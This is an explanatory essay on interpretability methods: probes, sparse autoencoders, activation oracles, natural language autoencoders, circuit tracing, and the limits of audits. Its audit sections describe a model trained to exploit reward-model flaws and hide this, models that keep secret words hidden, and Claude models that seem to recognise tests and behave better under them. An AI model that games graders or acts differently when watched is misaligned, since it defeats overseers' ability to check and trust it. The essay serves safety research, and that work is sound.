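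The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. A probe built from about 20 latents could, and it did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

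One reason appears to be that the autoencoder loses some of the information that carries over to new situations. When the researchers trained a plain probe on the activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, instead of the originals, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on new ones. Another possible explanation is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the plain probe combines many related ones. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

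The autoencoder helped the plain probe indirectly. One of the latents that best separated the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. Otherwise, the plain probe might have learned them and done worse.

As with the neuron descriptions, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when the danger is rare, even at an AUC of 0.999. A probe would get that score if it ranked one harmless prompt in 1,000 above every harmful one and the other harmless prompts below them all. With a million harmless prompts, 1,000 false alarms would rank above the first real case.

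*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a conclusion similar to the harmful-intent result, but across 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, judging grammar and telling human text from AI text. For each dataset, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and uses the one that does best on a validation set. They then tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to her options would improve her results on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, she would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and her average performance would fall slightly. The conclusion was the same when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In separate head-to-head tests, autoencoder probes did not beat plain ones when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

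An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this apparent advantage depended on the choice of baseline.

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which the autoencoder probe won |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of probe see only the last token | 2.2% |
| The autoencoder probe sees all tokens, the plain probe only the last | 19.6% |
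| Both kinds can use all tokens | 8.7% |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the same pattern, in which promising results for the autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had built a strong enough alternative.

The researchers also traced one failure to a single latent. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase. Its label was accurate for the English text but suggested a broader concept than the latent had learned.

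All of these tests began with a known property and labelled examples, which is where a plain probe is strongest. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and so could not have trained a probe to detect. For example, researchers studying false answers came across latents that seem to fire when the input mentions a person or thing the model can recall facts about.

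### Asking another model about an activation

Several newer methods aim to describe activations in ordinary language, so that developers do not need a labelled dataset for every question. One is the Activation Oracle, a copy of the language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They rescale each saved activation to the length of the oracle's residual stream vector at a placeholder, then add it to that vector.

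The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model has received. In others, it answers yes or no to questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the tokens that produced the activations. Researchers can make unlimited examples of the last kind from any text, and adding them usually improved the oracle's results on new tasks. Training the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

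To check the answers, the researchers needed models whose secrets they already knew, so they used ones that earlier researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On another task, in which a model followed a coded instruction and kept it hidden, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of three such tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method, which used only a model's inputs and outputs. That method simply had the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is", written as if the user were speaking.

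An oracle's correct answer doesn't always reveal much about the model. If the activation contains enough information to reconstruct the prompt, the oracle can answer from the reconstructed text, as any reader of the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this problem, called text inversion, as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle that says a user is angry may have recovered the user's angry words, whether or not the anger affected the model's processing.

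Karvonen and colleagues used 100 invented people to test whether oracles do more than reconstruct text. They trained models on facts about each person, such as a favourite food, and then gave the models a prompt containing only the person's name, so the answer was nowhere in the text. For the open models, the oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for a copy without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore do more than reconstruct text, but the open models gave the right fact over 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly.

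The oracle was never trained to express uncertainty, so it also answers when it can only guess, and the researchers report that it frequently guesses wrong. A developer who asked about a secret goal could get a fluent description of a goal that does not exist.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no set questions and no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for small errors, which the researchers report as a share of the variance explained:

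variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A pair that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first teach the verbalizer to imitate another Claude model's summaries of text. They also penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as training continues.

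The researchers check individual descriptions with other evidence. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with a different word, most often "mouse" or "house". The plan in the description was therefore related to the model's next line, although some of the altered lines made little sense.

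In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. The descriptions were useful here because they pointed to something the researchers could check independently.

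Many of the verbalizer's claims are false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes and trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about other details. The post tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

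In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write false summaries for the first stage of training. The pair that started from these summaries explained 68% of the variance, although more than 99% of its claims about new texts were false. The normal pair, which started from honest summaries, explained 70%, but its share of accurate claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during later training as reconstruction improved.

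The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, explained 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction score may therefore be weak evidence that the rest of the description is accurate. The experiment used a small model and relatively little training data, and Claude judged which claims were accurate. Training did correct some errors. When the researchers had Claude end every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training soon removed it, because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

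Critics also object that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given phrase. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the verbalizer can therefore hallucinate the thoughts a developer wants to monitor. Checks like the one in the Russian case help only when the description leads to something researchers can verify separately.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that does not need a second model to write descriptions. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each internal activation affects what the model later says, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, whether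 or not the model says them. J-space is the researchers' name for the set of representations that the lens picks out.

Anthropic's researchers tested these readings by intervening on the model. They report that once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When they prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still talked normally but could no longer do more demanding reasoning. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these patterns than a probe can provide, because removing them changed what the model could do.

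The averaging can still make a particular reading wrong. Suppose a pattern raises the score for "France" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is +1, so the lens would associate the pattern with "France" even in contexts where it makes the word less likely. A concept that has no convenient word might also appear under a misleading one.

More importantly for safety, the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. Even if the lens shows no sign of deception, the model may still have learned a habit of deceiving that doesn't pass through the J-space.

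### What audits have found

Developers have begun to use these tools to look for problems that ordinary tests miss. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

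The three successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the result does not show that the internals were essential. A simple search of the training data by meaning also worked well, which makes the success of the sparse autoencoders less impressive, though outside auditors often have no access to the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. These agents found the root cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. The technology website Noqta (2026) reports that they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the others. This is a clear improvement, but these agents still missed the hidden motive in more than four out of five attempts.

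Audits of real models have looked particularly for signs that a model detects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed its internal signal for being tested. A developer who looked only at the unmodified model's behaviour would have missed this.

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model seemed to suspect it was being tested without saying so. Noqta reports such signs in roughly 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The rate also fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

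This pattern would appear if the tool detects the model's suspicion, but also if the verbalizer only noticed that the text looked artificial, which is the text inversion problem again. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot check the measurements against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They rely on the pattern across different inputs and on agreement with other methods. In their audit of Claude Mythos Preview, they found a related behaviour in training records, where the model appeared to reason about how its answers would be graded without writing that reasoning down.

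These findings are useful even though they are uncertain. If a developer learns that a model may be recognising its tests, she can build more realistic ones and stop treating a perfect score as reassuring. It would be harder for her to show that the model had no hidden motives.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling it out

A single convincing example can establish that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, but partial readings cannot rule one out, because that would require a claim about every part of the model and every input.

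How much a clean audit should reassure a developer depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the audit finds a hidden goal if there is one | Chance that there is one after the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
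| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Even at a 15% detection rate, the top of the auditing agents' range, a clean result barely changes her estimate. Repeating the audit would help only if the new attempts could find what the earlier ones missed.

In the July 2025 interview *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he did not see "a realistic world" in which interpretability researchers understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want. He proposes combining imperfect methods instead. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises the idea as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. If a dangerous plan relied on one concept, detection at those rates would still miss it about 19% of the time, and the other techniques would need to catch those cases.

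Three methods that each catch 80% of dangerous mechanisms would together miss only 0.8%, if their misses were independent. But if one mechanism in ten is undetectable by all three, they would miss about 10%, and adding more methods that miss the same mechanisms would not help. Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders may well miss the same mechanisms, since both begin as copies of the model under study and both give their findings in words. A realistic behavioural test, or a search of the training data, is more likely to fail in different cases.

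Researchers can measure how often different methods miss the same secrets by planting secrets in models and trying every method on them. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they planted their secrets through narrow extra training, which changes a model much less than the full training process developers use. A set of methods could therefore find every planted secret and still miss a goal that arose by accident during ordinary training.

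## How much of a model's computation has been explained

Published estimates of how much of a language model researchers understand range from less than 0.01%, Jacob Hilton's figure for the best models, to 90% of neuron poles in Cammarata's audit. Anthropic's researchers found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and an interpretable substitute for one of their models predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. These percentages hardly conflict, because they measure different things.

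### What the percentages measure

| Measure | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | A substitute rebuilds every activation exactly |
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text as well with the substitute inserted as without it |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | A few parts reproduce one chosen behaviour in full |
| Share of prompts explained | Researchers find a satisfying account for every prompt they try |
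| Share of units labelled | Every neuron or latent has a description that passes some test |

Variance explained can be calculated in more than one way. The usual method, used in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), divides the total squared error across all activations by their total squared distance from the average, then subtracts the result from 1. Some software instead does this calculation separately for each activation and averages the results. For example, two activations might lie at squared distances of 100 and 1 from the average, and a substitute might rebuild them with squared errors of 10 and 0.9. The usual method gives 89%, while the other gives 50% because it weights both activations equally.

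A substitute can also explain nearly all of an activation's variance while omitting the part that affects the model's behavior. Suppose an activation has two entries, with variances of 99 and 1, and only the second affects whether the model refuses a request. A substitute that copies the first entry and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance, but the model's refusals no longer depend on the request.

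Faithfulness is a fraction of a much smaller total, because it is measured on one task at a time. The method in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) can narrow a circuit down to single attention heads at particular positions in the text. But a circuit with 95% faithfulness for choosing between "is" and "are" accounts for 95% of that task alone, which is a very small part of what the model does.

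These percentages cannot be combined into a total. Two circuits that each reproduce 95% of a behaviour may share most of their neurons. If researchers have labelled 90% of the neurons but can explain only a quarter of prompts, the failures might come from the unlabelled neurons, from interactions among the labelled ones, or from attention, which a count of neurons leaves out.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters a substitute

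To find out what a reconstruction error does to a model, researchers insert the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones and let the remaining layers run. The model's loss rises. Loss recovered compares this rise with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with substitute − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Setting a whole layer's residual stream to zero makes the model's predictions more or less random, so the denominator of the loss-recovered fraction is very large. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the substitute is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12, the substitute recovers 95% of the loss. A much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 would score 90% on the same scale, but that would not mean it explains 90% of the stronger model.

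Loss recovered also depends on how researchers choose to damage the model for comparison. *Your SAE looks solved* avoids that choice by comparing the rise in loss with the original loss, and warns readers not to confuse the resulting score with loss recovered.

| Score for the same substitute | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, compared with a loss of 12 | 1 − 0.5/10 | 95% |
| Loss recovered, compared with a loss of 7 after milder damage | 1 − 0.5/5 | 90% |
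| Score relative to the original loss | 1 − 0.5/2 | 75% |

Readers can't tell from "95% recovered" alone how much worse the model became. They also need the original loss and the loss when activations are replaced with zeros, which papers don't always report.

### Converting loss into training compute

A rise in loss is easier to judge when it is converted into an equivalent reduction in training compute. Developers know roughly how loss falls as training compute increases, so they can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as the damaged one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell approximately as compute to the power −0.05. Under that rule, a model with r times the loss was trained with 1/r²⁰ as much compute.

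| Rise in loss | Equivalent reduction in compute | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.8 times | 56% |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 15% |
| 12% | 9.6 times | 10% |
| 25% | 87 times | 1.2% |

The substitute that recovered 95% of the loss still raised the loss by 25%, which made the model equivalent to one trained with about 1% of the compute. The weaker model that scored 90% would have been trained with about 1/3,300 of the original model's compute.

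The best-known result comes from the 16-million-latent sparse autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. According to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), inserting its reconstructions into GPT-4 reduced the model's text prediction to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This result used one autoencoder at one layer, but researchers need to insert several to follow a computation across layers. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, considered it the best result he knew of. He guessed that most sparse autoencoders would reduce performance to the level of a model trained with 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less, though he found most papers' scores hard to convert into compute.

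By this measure, the neuron experiment by Tigges and colleagues did little damage, since its 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to losing less than half the compute. But keeping a model's strongest neurons doesn't explain them, and that experiment used a different model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method yields more understanding.

The conversion is rough because it assumes that loss could fall to zero, and nobody could predict real text perfectly. Suppose that 1.7 of a loss of 2.0 is unavoidable and that the rest is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. A 10% rise in loss then increases the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.5, which is equivalent to using 30 times less compute instead of 6.7 times less. A large model could also lose most of its specialised mechanisms and still predict common words well, because those predictions may depend on only a few mechanisms, so a compute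 figure of 10% doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured 10% of GPT-4's mechanisms.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers hoped that larger dictionaries would shrink the reconstruction error. The conference version of OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), fits this formula to its results:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. When C is one hundred-thousandth, the formula gives an error of 24%. When C is 1, far beyond anything the researchers tried, it gives 15%. The error never falls below 9%, so if the trend holds, the method would always leave part of the activation unexplained.

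The makeup of this remainder matters for the pessimists' argument. If it is mostly concepts that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, more latents should help. In *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested this by trying to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula.

If an autoencoder's dictionary lacks a concept, the resulting error should be predictable from a linear function of the activation. Without a latent for formality, for example, the autoencoder fails to rebuild the part of the activation that lies along the formality direction, and that part grows in proportion to the reading for formality. Errors can also arise because the encoder activates the wrong latents or because a concept isn't a single direction, and these errors need not be linear.

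The researchers found both linear and nonlinear error. New autoencoders learned the nonlinear part less well than the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered directions. The nonlinear error still matters, because it raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. Searching for a better combination of latents than the encoder picks explained more of the variance but reduced this error only slightly. Using autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the model reduced it further. These results are evidence against the idea that bigger dictionaries alone will explain the remaining error. A different kind of dictionary, such as one that represents curves, might still capture it.

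*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* slightly retrains the language model, rather than the autoencoder, so that the model works better with the autoencoder inserted. This narrows the gap in loss, but only for the retrained model. A developer who wants to understand the original would still have to show that the two models work alike.

### How circuit tracing works

A list of active latents doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for following the intermediate steps. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

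Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to explaining a model's computation. A latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a latent in a later layer depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoid this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by using transcoders, which replace an MLP's neurons entirely.

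Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. For instance, the rebuilt output of the third MLP is the sum of contributions from latents in the first three layers. This design lets one latent represent a signal that the original model repeats or amplifies over many layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million, with an average of 88 active per token.

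Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" that can run by itself. Its small errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt they study. If an MLP's output along some direction is 5 and the latents rebuild only 4.2, the researchers add a constant of 0.8, called an error node. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from every other, and hold them fixed.

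The error nodes make the corrected model's output identical to the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

With these quantities fixed, the latents' effects on one another add up, and the researchers draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. Each arrow is labeled with the activation of its source multiplied by a fixed weight. A "Texas" latent might receive 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 0.5 from an error node, for a total input of 4.5. The 0.5 is unexplained, because what an error node represents is unknown and it has no incoming arrows to trace back.

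Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. The researchers score what is left by its completeness, the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes or removed parts. For this table, the researchers prompted the model to finish the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group".

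| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read at a glance leaves out much of the model's computation, even for an acronym of four words. After pruning, the researchers label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand. They then turn groups of latents up or down in the original model and check whether the rest of the graph and the answer change as predicted.

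### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition makes a good test because researchers can run every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It answered every one correctly, and they investigated how it computed the answers.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows several calculations running in parallel. One path computes the last digit. Latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of endings, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer with varying precision, and one arrives at roughly 92. Combining the two kinds of information produces 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Almost no latent represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

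The latent for the pair of endings is there because the calculation needs a step between reading the two numbers and recognising their sum. A latent adds up the contributions it receives from the two numbers and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose a latent meant to detect a sum of 5 directly fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The combined total for those two cases is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers appear in the same positions. At least one of the latter two cases must then also have a high enough total, so the latent also fires for a sum of 4 or 6.

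The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of some latents. When they did this to "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down, while the estimate of the answer's size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The last digit looks like the result of adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments are better evidence that the paths are separate than that the graph describes each path exactly.

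Even in this simple domain, the researchers initially mislabelled the "6 and 9" latent. Ordinary text had led them to think it detected sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could plot the latent's activation for every pair of numbers. They point out that nobody can make such a plot for the many varieties of refusal.

### How much the graphs capture

The hardest test of coverage is to run the replacement model without error nodes. For the 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

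The research model has 17 MLP layers, so small errors in each could produce a 50% match. If each substitution had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same after all 17 substitutions about half the time. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% in this model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder was larger.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the Haiku prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a direct connection from "Dallas" to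 "Austin" alongside the route through "Texas", so an account of only the two-step route would be correct but incomplete.

Latents can also have the wrong level of detail for the question being studied. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A latent labelled "say 'during'" therefore covers only some of the contexts in which the model outputs that word. Researchers group such latents by hand, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

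Intervention experiments give mixed evidence about whether the graphs describe the original model's mechanisms. Across 20 prompts, the researchers compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the effects had the same order of size in both, and this is high enough for the graphs to suggest which parts to examine.

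When the researchers disturbed both the original model and the corrected replacement model, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over subsequent layers, so a graph can accurately predict a latent's effect on the next layer but not its effect ten layers later.

Some successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. If latent A feeds directly into latent B, turning A down will almost automatically reduce B, because the researchers calculated the arrow between them from the same weights and kept attention fixed. The real test is whether the change in B then affects later latents and the answer. The researchers also usually chose, for each group, the range of layers where the intervention had the greatest effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled on labels and groups before measuring the effects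 of the interventions, which supports their results.

### What attention and inactive latents hide

Because the method copies attention patterns from the original model, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", which the model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out how an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, a step that earlier methods could explain.

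In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that Haiku answered B because information came from option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers investigated further and found three "correct answer" latents, which they showed mattered, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

Explaining attention is laborious because how strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of latents, one from each token. If each token has 235 active latents, two tokens have up to 55,225 such pairs for every attention head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through these interactions and add them to the graphs. The 50% and one-quarter figures predate this method.

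The graphs also omit inactive latents, even though a latent's inactivity can determine the answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default when someone asks a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about a fictitious Michael Batkin. This method works when researchers already suspect what to compare, but tens of millions of latents are inactive on any prompt.

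### Replications and later improvements

Other groups can repeat this work because Anthropic released its tools. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which can also be used through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. Neuronpedia has published joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on one high-end graphics chip would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

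Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. This is a useful check because earlier work had already found part of the mechanism, a set of neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 latents and matched 59% of the model's tokens, close to Anthropic's result.

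The graph contained latents that looked right for the task. One fires just before the largest number in a series of dates, even if that number is a Roman numeral. But its direct effect on the answer hardly changed with the starting year, so it promoted 62 even for a war that began in 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. The known neurons adjusted to the starting year much more consistently. Goodfire chose its latents from a single prompt with a starting year of 11 and examined each one's effect in isolation, which may explain some of the difference. The replication confirms that the method finds relevant parts, but gives a reason to doubt that the method divides the computation the way the model does.

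Methods for training the dictionaries have improved gradually. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results from starting training from real activations instead of random numbers. In an early version of Claude Haiku 4.5, this reduced the number of active latents in the largest autoencoder by about 17% and its error by about 4%. The error reduction is relative, so an error of 20% would fall to 19.2%. The gains were smaller for a crosscoder, which covers several layers at once.

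*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews circuits, autoencoders and transcoders together. It aims to map the methods and does not combine the results into an overall measure of effectiveness.

### Which inputs an explanation has been tested on

All these scores also depend on the text the researchers used. In November 2026, testingthewaters argued that the test data determines how hard interpretability is, and asked what text Goodfire's neuron results were based on. If risks often arise in unusual situations, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, an explanation that works only on familiar text may not help much.

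An average can hide such a failure. Suppose 1% of the test set is unusual text, and a substitute raises the loss by 2% on ordinary text but doubles it on unusual text. If the original loss is the same for both, the average rise is 2.98%. A substitute that raises the loss by 3% on all text would have almost the same average.

*Domain-specific SAEs* used textbooks in subjects such as school biology and college mathematics. A general autoencoder raised the model's loss on this text, and the researchers trained smaller autoencoders on each subject to reverse part of the increase. They measured success as the share of the increase removed, which is another meaning of "loss recovered". For example, if the general autoencoder raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.5 and a specialised one brings it down to 2.3, the specialised one has recovered 40%. If the score were instead measured against a loss of 12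 with the activations set to zero, the same improvement would raise it from 95% to 97%.

Circuit tracing has failed on the kind of input that safety researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. They think the transcoder did badly because its training data contained little text like this.

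testingthewaters suggests five kinds of text for future tests:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated system
- random words and phrases strung together
- rare tokens or sequences that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

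The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", anyone who knows some geography can predict "Austin" without looking inside the model. The Texas circuit meets this standard only when it predicts something less obvious, such as the change to "Sacramento" when researchers swap in California. On random tokens, a reader has little idea what to expect, so even a partial explanation could be useful.

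The post contains no experiments, and the disguised malware request is a single example. Nobody yet knows how far coverage falls on unusual inputs in general.

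## Whether different methods find the same internal parts

Suppose two groups train sparse autoencoders on the same model, and both autoencoders reconstruct the activations equally well. One group finds a latent for abbreviations in court citations, and the other finds nothing like it. Reconstruction quality can't settle which group is right. If such disagreements are common, neither group can claim that its latents are what the model represents without another reason to prefer them.

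Because of this disagreement, a developer may find no latent about deception in a dictionary even if the model represents deception. Training the dictionary again might produce one.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their starting values

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

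Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired each latent with one in the other dictionary, using an algorithm that makes the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The researchers counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

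Two runs on a layer of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of their latents. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to label on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a model given that description scored 0.87 at predicting when the latent fired. The most similar latent in the other run had a vague label about characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some latents that people would find meaningful.

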